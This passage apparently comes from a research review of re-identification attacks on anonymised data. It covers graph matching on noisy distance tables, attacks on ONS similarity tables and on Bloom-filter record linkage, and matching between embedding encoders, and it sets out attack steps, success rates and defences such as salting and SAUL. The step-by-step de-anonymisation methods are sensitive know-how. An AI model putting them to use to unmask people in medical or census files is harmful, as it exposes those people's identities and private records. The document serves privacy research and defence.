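Noise protects people only by making the distances less accurate, which also makes them less useful to researchers. Kroll's working paper measures usefulness as the reciprocal of the variance of the error in the distances. This variance rises from 0.48 square kilometres at σ = 0.005 to 48.8 at σ = 0.05, so by this measure the table becomes about a hundred times less useful. Over the same range, precision at a threshold of 0.5 falls only from 0.98 to 0.63. The journal article uses a more practical measure, the share of records whose nearest neighbour stays the same after the noise is added, which also falls as the noise grows. Kroll concludes that in some cases enough noise to protect people would make useful analysis difficult.

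At the strongest setting, the typical error is about seven kilometres, which would hardly matter when comparing Bavaria with Saxony but would ruin a study of infections among neighbours.

Kroll and Schnell consider a re-identification risk above 25% too high, because it corresponds to groups of fewer than four people. Even with the strongest noise in the simulation (σ = 0.05), an attacker using a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 was right about 60% of the time.

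### How realistic is the attack?

The simulation gives the attacker several advantages, of which the overlap between the files is probably the largest. If a survey institute and an attacker each picked 500 of Germany's roughly 80 million people at random, the two samples would share anyone only about once in 320 attempts. An overlap of 50 is plausible only if the population is small or the attacker already has a good idea of who took part. Kroll gives the example of patients with a rare illness and doubts that the attack is practical against small samples from large populations. Heng, Armknecht and colleagues (2022), in *On the effectiveness of graph matching attacks against privacy-preserving record linkage*, also found that success fell sharply as the overlap shrank, although they tested a related attack on encoded names.

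The simulated files also contain no mistakes. The addresses are the same in both files before Kroll adds noise, and age and sex always agree. Kroll's method requires the labels to match exactly, so if one file has the wrong age for someone, or that person has moved into the next age band since the survey, the correct match never enters the product graph. The attacker could accept similar labels, as Kroll suggests for attributes such as height, but this adds wrong candidates and makes the search longer.

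People at the same address can be impossible to tell apart. Rows 9 and 10 in the file of writers belong to Simone de Beauvoir and Jean-Paul Sartre, who were both born in Paris in the twentieth century and wrote in French. They have the same label and the same distances to everyone else. The same would happen to two women of similar age in one block of flats. But a distance of zero may itself reveal something, as in the phone data Kroll mentions that shows a married woman in the same place as her best friend's husband.

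One test used real locations, though of hospitals rather than people. Kroll and Schnell sampled two files of 400 hospitals from a list of 847 in England, with 40 hospitals in both files. They used the first two characters of each hospital's trust code as the label, which left 7,976 candidate matches. They also distorted the distances with their own masking method. Precision was still nearly 0.5 at a fairly strong setting and stayed at about 0.25 however far they increased the distortion. On simulated German records, the strongest settings reduced precision almost to zero. They suggest that the difference comes from the German graph being about twice as large.

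### Does the size of the search protect people?

Kroll sees the difficulty of the calculation as a barrier for the attacker. Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every graph. Kroll compares this to the difficulty of factoring large numbers, on which many encryption systems depend. In tests on random graphs with one in ten possible edges present, the program took 22 seconds for 10,000 vertices and 51 minutes for 30,000. An ordinary computer could not handle significantly larger graphs.

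The comparison with encryption is weak, however, because designers of encryption systems choose numbers that are hard to factor, whereas a problem can be NP-hard even if most of the graphs that occur in practice are easy. In Kroll's own tests, the search through 30,000 vertices took four seconds when the graph had 1% of the possible edges instead of 10%. An attacker gets a graph this sparse whenever the noise is low enough to allow a narrow tolerance, which is also when the matches are most reliable.

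Other fields solve the same problem routinely. Parra, Chin and colleagues (2019), in *A Practical Maximum Clique Algorithm for Matching with Pairwise Constraints*, align three-dimensional scans by joining candidate pairs of points whose distances agree and then finding the largest clique. Often more than 95% of the candidate pairs in such data are wrong. Their program solved a case with 2,000 candidate pairs in 0.06 seconds and typically needed seconds to minutes on an ordinary computer. Vandierendonck (2025), in *Less is More*, presented a program up to 38.9 times as fast as an earlier one. *Lossless Reductions and Hybrid Sampling for Phylogeny Using the Maximum Compatibility Criterion* (2026) reports that two exact programs handled graphs built from up to 20,000 sequences, although a few runs took much longer than the rest. Both programs can also stop at a time limit and return the largest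 clique found so far. That would often be enough for an attacker, who needs a clique large enough to be credible but doesn't need proof that it is the largest.

Kroll's limit of roughly 2,000 records per file therefore applies only to one program on the computers of 2015, and data holders shouldn't rely on it. Size still offers some protection, because doubling both files quadruples the number of candidate matches. It matters most when the attacker has no labels such as age or sex. Without them, two files of 500 records produce 250,000 candidate matches. Kroll's program could handle 30,000, or about 170 records in each file, which fits Kroll and Schnell's remark that the attack can work without age or sex on small files.

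### When the distances come from a trained model

It is about as plausible for embeddings as for homes that the attacker has a list of named people, since many photographs and texts are online under their subjects' or authors' names. But it is doubtful that the attacker can calculate roughly the same distances from them. Two people who look up the same addresses get almost the same coordinates, and therefore almost the same distances, whatever program they use, whereas two encoders may place the same photographs at quite different distances from each other.

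Using the same encoder solves only part of this problem. A person's home address is usually the same in both files, but the photograph in a hospital's records is rarely the one on the patient's social media page. The encoder therefore produces two different embeddings, and every distance from that person to the others changes. In the example of the writers, the two sets of distances between the four shared people differed by at most two kilometres, while a tolerance of 30 kilometres would have been enough to confuse Cervantes with Lope de Vega.

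## Has matching by similarity worked against data that agencies encode?

Agencies that link records across databases have to hide names while still recognising that Jon Doe in one file and John Doe in another are probably the same man. They usually replace the names with codes that can still be compared to measure how similar the original names are. Anyone who has the codes and an ordinary list of names can calculate the similarities within each set and compare them, much as Kroll's attacker does with distances between homes. Researchers have attacked several such systems, using published descriptions of the methods and public or artificial data instead of an agency's own files.

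### Similarity tables at the UK Office for National Statistics

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) replaced names with keyed hashes, a method it described in a series of reports called *Beyond 2011*. A hash function always turns the same text into the same fixed-length code, and nobody can run it backwards. This alone doesn't protect names well enough, because an attacker can hash every surname in the telephone book and see which codes appear in the file. A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an attacker without the key cannot produce the codes.

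A keyed hash gives Smith and Smyth unrelated codes, which makes misspelled names impossible to link. The ONS therefore added a table that listed pairs of coded names with a score for how similar the original names were. The score came from SPEDIS, a function in the statistics program SAS that gives 0 for identical names and higher numbers for less similar ones. The table contained only scores up to 25 and did not encode them.

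Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) pointed out in *Vulnerabilities in the use of similarity tables in combination with pseudonymisation* that the key does not protect the scores, because anyone with a list of surnames can run the same function and get the same numbers. They did this with about 351,000 Australian surnames and sorted each name's scores from lowest to highest. More than 56% of the names had a list of scores that no other name shared. An attacker can identify such a name by finding the coded row with the same scores.

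An attacker can also start from a single name. The same surname always gets the same code, so the most frequent code in a British file can be identified as Smith. In the Australian table, Smith has scores with 206 other names, and 196 of them have unique lists of scores. An attacker who knows the code for Smith can therefore identify those 196 names in one step, then repeat the step from each of them.

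The ONS told Culnane and colleagues that its real table also contained misspelled and badly scanned names, such as ones with an 8 in place of a B. An attacker's list would lack many of these, so complete rows would no longer agree. Culnane and colleagues therefore tested an attack that needs only part of the table:

1. Treat both tables as graphs, with names or codes as vertices and scores as edges. The edges have a direction, because the SPEDIS score from one name to another can differ from the score in reverse.
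2. Find names whose combination of incoming and outgoing scores is unique in the attacker's graph, and keep those that also match a unique code in the full graph. These are the starting points.
3. Follow the edges from each starting point. If a score occurs only once on both sides, the name and the code at the far end belong together. If several edges have the same score, compare the other scores of the names they lead to.
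4. Continue from the newly matched names until no more turn up.

For the test, they drew random samples from a table of 390,523 surnames and gave the attacker only the sampled names:

| Share of names known | Names known | Starting points | Names matched | Share of known names matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 390,523 | 22,381 | 362,934 | 93% |
| 80% | 312,418 | 10,113 | 279,769 | 90% |
| 60% | 234,314 | 3,251 | 194,958 | 83% |
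| 40% | 156,209 | 533 | 108,256 | 69% |
| 20% | 78,105 | 23 | 24,191 | 31% |
| 10% | 39,052 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

All the matches were correct. Both sides apply the same function to identically spelled names, so the scores agree exactly and the attacker doesn't have to allow for differences, unlike in Kroll's simulation. The attack failed at 10% only because it found no starting point. Culnane and colleagues do not count this as protection, because the frequency of the name Smith alone would have provided a starting point.

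The last column gives matches as a share of the names the attacker already knew. At 20%, the 24,191 matched names are only about 6% of the whole table. But the samples treat common and rare surnames alike, while a real attacker would know all the common ones. So the share of people whose surnames an attacker could recover is probably larger than the share of surnames.

A name that resembles no other has no scores and is safe from this attack. In the 10% sample, 21% of the names were isolated, but in the 90% sample fewer than 1% were. Culnane and colleagues suspect that the misspelled names in the ONS table would help the attacker by connecting names that would otherwise be isolated, but they could not check this because they had no access to the table.

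A recovered surname does not identify anyone by itself. But the ONS also used similarity scores for first names, so an attacker could probably decode both and attach a full name to many records. A common name like John Smith would still leave many candidates.

### Was anyone's data exposed?

Culnane and colleagues stress that their work was not an attack on the ONS's Statistical Research Environment, the isolated system that held the data. Its rules limit what researchers may take in and out, and nobody breached them. The tables were still a weakness, because the ONS had written that the method was "designed to resist all currently-feasible attacks" and might later be used in less controlled settings. The ONS also argued in a report that reversing the hashes would take tools that researchers in the environment did not have. This attack needs no hashing tools, and many of the fingerprints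 are short enough for an ordinary person to memorise.

Culnane and colleagues recommended that the ONS never use the tables outside the secure environment and that its procedures treat the data inside as identifiable. They also praised the ONS for publishing its method in enough detail for outsiders to find the fault.

### Linking records with Bloom filters

Medical researchers often use a different encoding, whose codes show how similar two names are. *Breaking BAD?* (Armknecht and Schäfer, 2026) lists examples including a national cohort study in Switzerland, a programme that linked the health records of more than a million Australian patients, and a project that linked official records of about 114 million Brazilians.

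All of these used Bloom filters. A Bloom filter is a row of bits, often 1,000 of them, that all start at 0. The data holder cuts a name into overlapping pairs of letters, so that JonDoe becomes Jo, on, nD, Do and oe. The data holder then runs each pair through 10 to 20 keyed hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. JohnDoe becomes Jo, oh, hn, nD, Do and oe. It shares four pairs with JonDoe, so the two rows have many 1s in the same places.

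The usual measure of similarity is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. For the letter pairs of JonDoe and JohnDoe, it is 2 × 4 / (5 + 6) = 0.73. The coefficient for the bits is usually higher, because different letter pairs sometimes map to the same position.

Heng and colleagues describe who sees what in such a linkage. Each hospital gives every record a random number. It sends the numbers and the encoded names to a linkage unit, and the numbers and the medical data to a researcher. The linkage unit tells the researcher which numbers belong to the same person. If the unit decodes a name, it learns that this person is in the hospital's database, which is membership inference. To learn the diagnosis as well, the unit would need the researcher's file, where the same random numbers would link the name to the medical data.

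### Recognising names by their neighbours

Earlier attacks on Bloom filters looked for bit patterns that occur often and probably stand for common letter pairs. Two newer encodings, tabulation min-hashing and two-step hashing, scramble the letter pairs more thoroughly to prevent this. Vidanage, Christen and colleagues (2020), in *A Graph Matching Attack on Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, ignored the bit patterns and used only the similarities between codes, so their attack applies to any encoding that allows someone to calculate them. The attacker could be the linkage unit itself. It has the encoded file and a list of named people from the same population, but not the key. The attack has four steps:

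1. Build a similarity graph for the codes and another for the names. An edge joins two vertices if their similarity is above a threshold, between 0.2 and 0.4 in the tests.
2. Describe each vertex by a list of numbers. These include how many records share the value, how long it is (counted in letter pairs or in 1s), how many neighbours it has, the highest, lowest and average similarity to them, and how closely the neighbours are connected.
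3. Compare the lists from the two graphs by cosine similarity. A preliminary sorting step avoids comparing every code with every name.
4. Pair codes with names one to one, and accept the pairs with the strongest agreement.

The attack compares how similar a name is to the other names with how similar a code is to the other codes, so it never has to compare a name with a code directly.

The encoding distorts the similarities, and Vidanage and colleagues found that correcting for this often made a large difference. An attacker who can guess the settings, such as the number of hash functions, can estimate how encoded similarities relate to plain ones and adjust the plain ones to fit. Vidanage and colleagues tested the attack on an artificial census file of 25,343 people, which Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had made for practising record linkage. The table gives the percentage of people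 whom the attack matched correctly, averaged over many settings:

| Encoding | First and last name, unadjusted | First and last name, adjusted | With street, unadjusted | With street, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter | 21.5 | 39.8 | 10.0 | 67.3 |
| Tabulation min-hashing | 54.0 | 55.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |
| Two-step hashing | 27.2 | 58.8 | 0.4 | 22.5 |

On the names of the Titanic's 1,317 passengers, more than 80% of the attack's most confident matches were correct for all three encodings. Vidanage and colleagues conclude that encoding more attributes makes the attack less accurate, because different people begin to have similar neighbourhoods. Most results in their table fit this, but for Bloom filters after adjustment, adding the street raised the success rate from 39.8% to 67.3%.

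These tests gave the attacker an unusually good list of names. In the census and Titanic tests, the attacker's list was a plain-text copy of the encoded file. In a third test, the attacker's list and the encoded file were snapshots of the same 100,000 North Carolina voters, taken two months apart.

### How many people must be in both files?

Heng and colleagues made this their main objection. They measured overlap as twice the number of people who appear in both files, divided by the total number of records in the two files, so it is 100% when the files contain the same people. They encoded 4,000 records from the Eurostat file and gave the attacker the same 4,000 plus a growing number of others. With complete overlap, the attack was always right. Accuracy dropped sharply as overlap fell from 100% to 90%, and below 90% the attack made no correct matches. Each figure is the best of 400 runs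 with different settings. Heng and colleagues could pick the best run only because they knew the right answers, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

The attack worked at lower overlap between the files when the people came from the same neighbourhood, and it still had some success at 88% overlap. Heng and colleagues suspect this is because relatives at one address share a surname and street, which gives each record a more distinctive set of similar records. The attack never succeeded when one file was a subset of the other, with 1,000 to 5,000 records against 10,000.

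An overlap above 90% is rare in practice. If a hospital has 100,000 patients in a city of a million, even an attacker with a complete register of residents has an overlap of only 18%.

But this limit applies to Vidanage and colleagues' method, not to similarity matching in general. The overlap in Kroll's smaller simulation was only 10%, and the attack still identified most of the shared people when the noise was low. Culnane and colleagues' attacker, who knew 40% of the surnames, had an overlap of 57% and matched 69% of the known names. These attacks probably worked despite partial overlap because they relied on distances or scores between individual pairs. Adding a stranger to a file changes the number of neighbours and the average similarity of everyone the stranger resembles, but not the distance between two people who are in both files. However, Kroll's attacker also knew everyone's age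 band and sex, and Culnane and colleagues had exact scores, so either method might work less well on Bloom filters.

Heng and colleagues suggested adding fake records to the encoded file to reduce the overlap. Adding one fake record for every four real ones cut the attack's accuracy from 100% to zero. They reported the resulting overlap as 80%, although their formula gives 89%. Fake records may be a weaker defence against an attacker who uses individual scores, because the scores between real people stay the same.

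Another countermeasure is salting, which uses different keys for different groups of people. Chen, Schnell and colleagues (2022) studied it for Bloom filters in *Salting as a Countermeasure against Attacks on Privacy Preserving Record Linkage Techniques*. If each year of birth had its own key, for example, similarities between people born in different years would be meaningless, and the attacker would have many small graphs instead of one large one. The drawback is that a wrong year of birth in one file would prevent a correct link.

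*Developing realistic attack models for privacy preserving record linkage*, the final report on a project funded by the DFG, Germany's main research funder, concludes that salting significantly reduces the chance of success and that attacks succeed far less often under realistic conditions than earlier publications suggested. However, the project's team also examined the protocol used by German cancer registries in *Cryptanalysis of the Record Linkage Protocol used by German Cancer Registries* (2024) and found it more vulnerable to almost trivial attacks than earlier work had suggested.

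### Breaking the last encoding that had resisted

Heng and colleagues concluded in 2022 that graph matching was no reason to stop using these encodings. Two of them, Armknecht and Heng, re-examined the attack in Schäfer, Armknecht and Heng (2024), *R+R*. According to Armknecht and Schäfer, that study showed graph matching can recover names from most existing encodings, including Bloom filters, tabulation min-hashing and two-step hashing, and they no longer consider any of these secure.

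The revised attack replaces the hand-picked features with ones learned by Node2Vec, a program that gives every vertex a list of numbers reflecting its surroundings in the graph. Node2Vec places the two graphs in unrelated coordinate systems, so the attacker has to find the rotation that best aligns the two sets of points without knowing any correct pairs. The last step again pairs codes with names one to one.

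The attacker's list still has to overlap with the encoded file, and Armknecht and Schäfer do not say by how much. The project's code page, *Graph Matching Attacks Against Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, defines the success rate as the share of people in both files whom the attack matches correctly. If the overlap is small, a high rate could still mean that only a few people were matched. Attacking files of up to 5,000 records takes no more than a powerful laptop.

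One encoding had withstood the attack. In *Strengthening privacy-preserving record linkage using diffusion* (Armknecht, Heng and Schnell, 2023), each bit of the final code is the XOR of several Bloom filter bits, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The codes of two records then look unrelated unless the records are very similar. With the recommended settings, the ordinary graph attack identified 2 of 1,000 people.

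Armknecht and Schäfer broke this encoding using relationships among groups of records instead of pairs. For example, four people might be called Anna Smith, Anna Jones, Ben Smith and Ben Jones. Nearly every letter pair in these names occurs in exactly two of the four records. The exceptions are the four pairs that span a first name and a surname, such as the last letter of Anna and the first of Smith. If the attacker combines the four codes by XOR, letter pairs that occur twice approximately cancel out, so the result has unusually few 1s. The attacker looks for groups of codes that cancel in this way and groups of names whose codes should. The attacker then connects the members of each group, which gives one graph of codes and one of names, and runs the usual attack on the two graphs.

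This attack identified 905 of 1,000 people with the recommended settings and up to 91.6% with others, in under an hour. Armknecht and Schäfer built the file for the attack from generated names. It combined only 40 first names, 25 surnames and two cities, so groups like the four above were common. They could not use the standard test files, which contain too few such groups. The result shows that the encoding reveals more than its designers intended, but not how many patients in a real hospital file an attacker could name. The attack also failed once the encoding used 20 hash functions instead of 10.

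Other researchers have proposed replacements, among them Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Secure privacy-preserving record linkage system from re-identification attack*, and *Embedding based Encoding Scheme for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage* (2025), which builds its codes from embeddings. Armknecht and Schäfer's own is SAUL, short for Scheme for Anonymous, Utility-preserving Linkage. It assigns each letter pair several random rows of bits, usually four. For each of the four sets, a record's letter pairs vote on every bit and the majority decides. The final code is the XOR of the four results. If two records of equal length have a Dice similarity of *s*, the expected share of bits on which their codes agree is

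½ + ½ · ((2/π) · arcsin *s*)⁴.

Identical records agree on every bit. Records with a similarity of 0.9 agree on about 63% of bits, and those with a similarity of 0.5 agree on 50.6%. Two unrelated codes of 1,024 bits agree on about half, give or take 1.6 percentage points, so the attacker can't distinguish a similarity of 0.5 from no similarity.

In Armknecht and Schäfer's tests, neither the ordinary graph attack nor the new one did better than guessing against SAUL. SAUL also linked records slightly better than the encoding it replaces, scoring 97.7% against 96.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and false links. Plain Bloom filters scored about 99%. Armknecht and Schäfer have no proof that SAUL is secure and don't see how to derive one from a standard cryptographic assumption. The encoding it replaces had also withstood every known attack for about three years.

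### What every linkable encoding reveals

Any encoding that is useful for linkage leaks some information. Armknecht and Schäfer define a database's similarity graph as having one vertex per record and an edge between every two records that would be linked by comparing their plain names. The linkage unit can draw this graph from any such encoding, because its job is to find out which codes to link.

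At best, an encoding reveals only which records are similar. Armknecht and Schäfer express this as a game in which an attacker chooses two databases with the same similarity graph, receives an encoded copy of one and guesses which it is. The encoding is secure if no practical attacker does noticeably better than chance. No existing encoding meets this standard, because the codes of very similar records also reveal how similar they are. Armknecht and Schäfer therefore also consider a weaker version, in which the two databases must have the same scores for all linked pairs. The 2023 encoding fails even that version. Armknecht and Schäfer tested it on two databases of 1,000 random records with no similar pairs, where half the records in one database were combinations of others. Their attack told the two apart perfectly.

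How much the graph helps an attacker depends on how many edges it has. If each person appears once in a file and only near-identical records count as similar, almost every vertex is isolated, and isolated vertices look alike. In the test files that Armknecht and Schäfer examined, fewer than 0.5% of pairs had a similarity of 0.5 or more. In a file of 100,000 records, that could still mean up to 500 neighbours per record on average, but SAUL hides most of them because only the closest stand out from chance.

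Record linkage can tolerate the loss of the moderate similarities that SAUL erases, because it only has to recognise records that are almost the same. Clustering and nearest-neighbour searches also use those similarities, so removing them would make distances published for those purposes much less useful.

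## How closely must two sets of distances agree, and do embedding models agree that closely?

Kroll's attacker could tolerate errors of several kilometres because the files were small. In a file of 500 people spread over Germany, most have no neighbour within five kilometres. In a file of a million, a typical person has hundreds of neighbours that close, and errors of that size would mix them up. Larger files therefore require the two sets of distances to agree more closely. The number of attributes behind the distances also matters, and it is the biggest difference between embeddings and homes.

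### How much error a map allows

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied an idealised version of the problem in *Random Graph Matching in Geometric Models*. One file contains *n* people with *d* attributes each, all normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A second file contains the same people in a secret order, with random errors of standard deviation σ added to every attribute. The attacker sees only the distances between people within each file, without labels such as age or sex, and has to work out the order.

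Their method double-centres both tables, turns each into a set of points, and searches for the rotation and pairing that bring the two sets closest. If *d* is small compared with the logarithm of *n*, the method matches everyone correctly when σ is much smaller than n^(−2/d), and all but a tiny share of people when σ is much smaller than n^(−1/d).

A rough calculation explains these formulas. The chance that two people lie within a small distance *r* of each other is proportional to r^d. A file of *n* people has about n²/2 pairs, so the closest pair is roughly n^(−2/d) apart, while a typical person's nearest neighbour is roughly n^(−1/d) away. An attacker who wants every match to be correct needs errors smaller than the first distance, but one who accepts a few mistakes only needs errors smaller than the second.

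For a million people, the formulas give these limits, in standard deviations of an attribute:

| Attributes | Limit for matching everyone | Limit for matching almost everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.063 |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so they give only orders of magnitude. Suppose the two attributes are map coordinates, and homes have a standard deviation of 200 kilometres in each direction, which is about right for Germany. Matching almost everyone then requires errors well below 200 metres, and matching everyone requires errors well below 20 centimetres.

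For 500 people, the theory predicts many correct matches but not a complete set when the noise is between about 400 metres and nine kilometres. Kroll's noise was between 550 metres and 5.6 kilometres, and the results matched this prediction. The comparison is loose, though, because Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker has no labels and that everyone is in both files.

Wang and colleagues also proved that no method can do better, even if the attacker sees the attributes themselves. In principle, then, publishing distances instead of coordinates gives no extra protection against this kind of matching. The attacker needs more computation, but a fast method that Umeyama published in 1988, which compares the eigenvectors of the two tables, comes close to the same limits when *d* is small.

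### Why more attributes help the attacker

Two strangers may easily agree on two attributes by chance, but almost never on several hundred. Yang and Chung (2024), in *Exact Graph Matching in Correlated Gaussian-Attributed Erdős-Rényi Model*, cite a condition by Dai and colleagues that shows how quickly this helps. It applies to an attacker who sees the attributes. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's value in one file and the same person's value in the other. The attacker can match everyone if, with a small margin,

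(d/4) · log(1/(1 − ρ²)) ≥ log n.

Each attribute adds the same amount of evidence, and the total has to reach log *n*, which is 13.8 for a million people. When the errors are small, 1 − ρ² is about σ², and the condition becomes σ ≤ n^(−2/d), the limit that Wang and colleagues found. For a million people, the required correlation falls steeply as attributes are added:

| Attributes | Correlation needed to match everyone |
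|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9999999999995 |
| 5 | 0.99999 |
| 50 | 0.82 |
| 768 | 0.26 |

A correlation of 0.26 means the errors are more than three times as large as the differences between people. Many text encoders produce 768 numbers, so by this formula even a very poor copy of the embeddings would be enough.

The formula assumes that the attributes are independent, but the numbers in an embedding depend on one another. An embedding of 768 numbers may therefore contain only as much evidence as a few dozen independent attributes, as with Kaplan and colleagues' GPS trips.

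### Matching tables with hundreds of dimensions

Neither result directly covers distances between embeddings, because Wang and colleagues' limits require *d* to be small compared with 13.8, and Dai and colleagues' attacker sees the coordinates. An attacker with only distances also has to find how one set of points is rotated relative to the other. Describing that rotation takes one angle on a map and 294,528 angles in 768 dimensions.

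Until 2026, the best results for this case required almost perfect correlation, even for an attacker with unlimited computing power. Niu, Schramm and Xu (2026) proved in *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* that a much weaker correlation is enough. Their method matches everyone in a large file if ρ² is above about 0.58, and its computing time grows only as a power of the file's size. In this setting, ρ² is roughly the correlation between the two tables' scores, so an attacker whose table of similarities has a correlation of 0.6 with the published one could in theory match a sufficiently large file completely.

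The method describes each record by a long list of numbers, one for each tree shape. Each tree starts at the record and branches out to other records through the attributes they share. The method computes the number for a shape by multiplying the values along each tree of that shape and adding up the products. It always uses an attribute's values in pairs, one from each of two records, because an unknown rotation changes individual values but not the dot products between records. The method matches two records if their lists are similar enough.

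The 0.58 threshold comes from how quickly the number of tree-shaped patterns grows with their size. Each additional link weakens the evidence from a single pattern, multiplying it by ρ⁴, but multiplies the number of different tree shapes by about 2.96. The total evidence grows with tree size if ρ⁴ × 2.96 is greater than 1, or equivalently if ρ² is above 0.58.

Once nearly all the records are matched, the method pairs up the rest by comparing their similarities to the people already matched. These similarities will be correlated if two records belong to the same person and unrelated if they don't. A real attacker could get the same kind of starting point from known records.

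Niu and colleagues show that an attacker with unlimited computing power can succeed with even less agreement, as long as ρ² exceeds, up to a constant factor, the larger of (log *n*)/*d* and √((log *n*)/*n*). For 1,000 records and 768 dimensions, the larger value is 0.08. The attack in their proof has to find the best of all possible pairings, which is NP-hard in general.

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I*, go further in one respect. Their attacker sees only whether each pair of records is more similar than some threshold, not the scores themselves. They prove that any fixed positive correlation is still enough to match everyone in a large file, in a time that grows as a power of the file's size. This power can be very large. The method tries every possible set of matches for *K* records and uses each one to match the rest, which takes about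 n^(K+2) steps for a file of *n* records. Their reasoning suggests that *K* has to be greater than 1/r⁴, where *r* is the correlation between the two tables of yes-or-no entries. If *r* is 0.8, three records are enough, and a file of 1,000 takes about 10¹⁵ steps, which is within reach of a large computing cluster. If *r* is 0.5, it takes 17 records and about 10⁵⁷ steps, which is not possible.

Almost all of this work goes into guessing. An attacker who already knows who 17 of the records belong to can skip the guessing, which could make an otherwise impossible calculation easy. The remaining work takes roughly n³ steps, or a billion for 1,000 records.

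Both theorems describe very large files, and it's hard to say whether a real collection is large enough. They require *d* to be at least some unspecified power of log *n*. For a million people, the square of log *n* is 191 and the cube is 2,637, so an embedding of 768 numbers may or may not be long enough.

Real embeddings also differ from the theorems' idealised data in ways that both help and hurt the attacker. The theorems assume a round cloud of points, a shape on which Turgay and colleagues' attack fails, whereas real embeddings are more spread out in some directions than others. But the theorems also assume that everyone is in both files, and Vidanage and colleagues' attack failed without nearly complete overlap.

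### Finding out which encoder the holder used

An attacker who has the holder's encoder only has to deal with differences between the two sets of records, so some holders may prefer not to reveal which encoder they use.

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, showed that a search service can reveal its encoder even if it returns only a few documents, without scores and in no particular order. The attacker needs a copy of the documents that the service searches, such as Wikipedia, and a list of encoders it might be using. The attack has three steps:

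1. Embed the documents with every encoder on the list.
2. Send the service a query, and run the same query on each copy.
3. Cross off every encoder that returns a different set of documents, and repeat until one is left.

The researchers tested the attack on 13 freely available encoders, using about 7,400 passages from a web search data set. When the service returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 automatically written questions were enough to tell the encoders apart. When it returned five, 4,547 were, because longer lists are more likely to differ between encoders. An attacker who picked questions at random needed only a few on average. All eleven strings of random letters that the researchers tried also worked, as did all eleven instructions such as "Short answer only".

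Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, did not stop the attack. With three documents, the number of successful questions rose to 1,860. Returning only documents above a minimum similarity worked better. With a minimum of 0.6, only 194 questions succeeded, and no random strings or instructions did. But a minimum can also make the service useless, depending on the encoder. The encoder LaBSE found 54% of the relevant passages without a minimum and 2% with a minimum of 0.6, while e5-large-v2 lost none even at 0.75.

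Collections of personal records rarely meet the attack's main condition. An outsider doesn't have a copy of a hospital's patient files and can't repeat its searches. But if the hospital publishes a similarity matrix, an attacker could use a few known records instead. With the text of five records, the attacker can calculate the ten similarities between them using each encoder on the list and compare the results with the matrix. Only the right encoder should reproduce all ten to several decimal places, unless the hospital has rounded the published values or added noise.

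Neither approach can identify an encoder that isn't on the list. If the hospital has trained its encoder further on its own patients' data, the attacker will learn only that none of the candidates fits.

### Two encoders rarely give the same scores

An attacker who can't get the holder's encoder has to use another one, and the scores may then be on quite different scales. Raelijohn and colleagues' tests of minimum similarities show how different. For each query, they took the 1,000 documents that an encoder ranked highest and counted how many had a cosine similarity above the minimum:

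| Encoder | Above 0.50 | Above 0.60 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 |
| gtr-t5-base | 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 436 | 133 | 12 |
| LaBSE | 47 | 1 | 0 |

A fixed tolerance like Kroll's would be useless between e5-large-v2 and LaBSE because their scores are on different scales. An attacker could correct for this by replacing each score with its rank among all the scores in its table, much as Vidanage and colleagues adjusted the similarities of plain names to fit those of the codes.

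Ranks help only if both encoders order the pairs of records similarly. Raelijohn and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Caspari and colleagues, which found that encoders often agree on the overall arrangement of a collection but not on the closest matches. The overlap between encoders in the ten documents returned for a query was low and varied a lot. The attack on search services depends on this disagreement, because it could not tell encoders apart if they all returned the same three documents for every question.

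### Pairing images and words by distance alone

In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) tested how far such partial agreement goes by trying to pair images with words using only the distances within each group. An image encoder places pictures of cats closer to pictures of dogs than to pictures of aeroplanes, and a text encoder does the same with the words. For each class, they averaged the embeddings of many images into one point and the embeddings of several phrases into another. They then looked for the pairing that made the two distance tables agree best. This is Kroll's problem without labels and with complete overlap.

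Ten classes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check them all. Of more than 30 image encoders tested, most did better than the 10% expected from guessing. The best result was 80% correct on one set of ten classes and 100% on another.

For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues started with collections of 100 classes and selected those on which the image and text encoders agreed best. The method paired many of these sets accurately when they had fewer than about 40 classes, but accuracy fell as the sets grew. The researchers needed to know the correct pairs to select the classes, and an attacker wouldn't know them.

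The search is also slow because its computing time grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. Matching 1,000 records would take almost ten million times as long as matching 40. Faster approximate methods were much less accurate. In a test with ten classes, the pairing with the best possible agreement was entirely correct. One approximate method found pairings whose distances agreed far better than a random pairing's, but only 38% of the pairs were correct.

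Schnaus and colleagues conclude that no one can yet match arbitrary embeddings this way with existing models. Some ideas, such as freedom of speech, hardly appear in images, and some sets of classes are so symmetrical that several pairings fit equally well.

Matching people would be harder in some respects. Averaging over many images smooths out the differences between pictures, but an attacker may have only one photograph of each person. Faces also resemble one another more than cats resemble aeroplanes. However, two encoders trained to recognise faces probably agree with each other more than an image encoder agrees with a text encoder.

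### Translating between encoders without examples

An attacker who has the embeddings themselves can use a more powerful method. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a program that translates embeddings from an unknown encoder into those of a known one. It doesn't need the unknown encoder or any text that both encoders have embedded. The method relies on the idea that encoders trained on similar tasks arrange meanings in nearly the same way, and that the differences can be learned.

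vec2vec consists of neural networks that map both kinds of embedding into a shared space and back out again. Several goals guide the training:

- Translated embeddings should look like real ones from the other encoder. A second set of networks tries to tell them apart, and the translator learns to fool it.
- An embedding translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.
- The similarities between embeddings should stay the same after translation.

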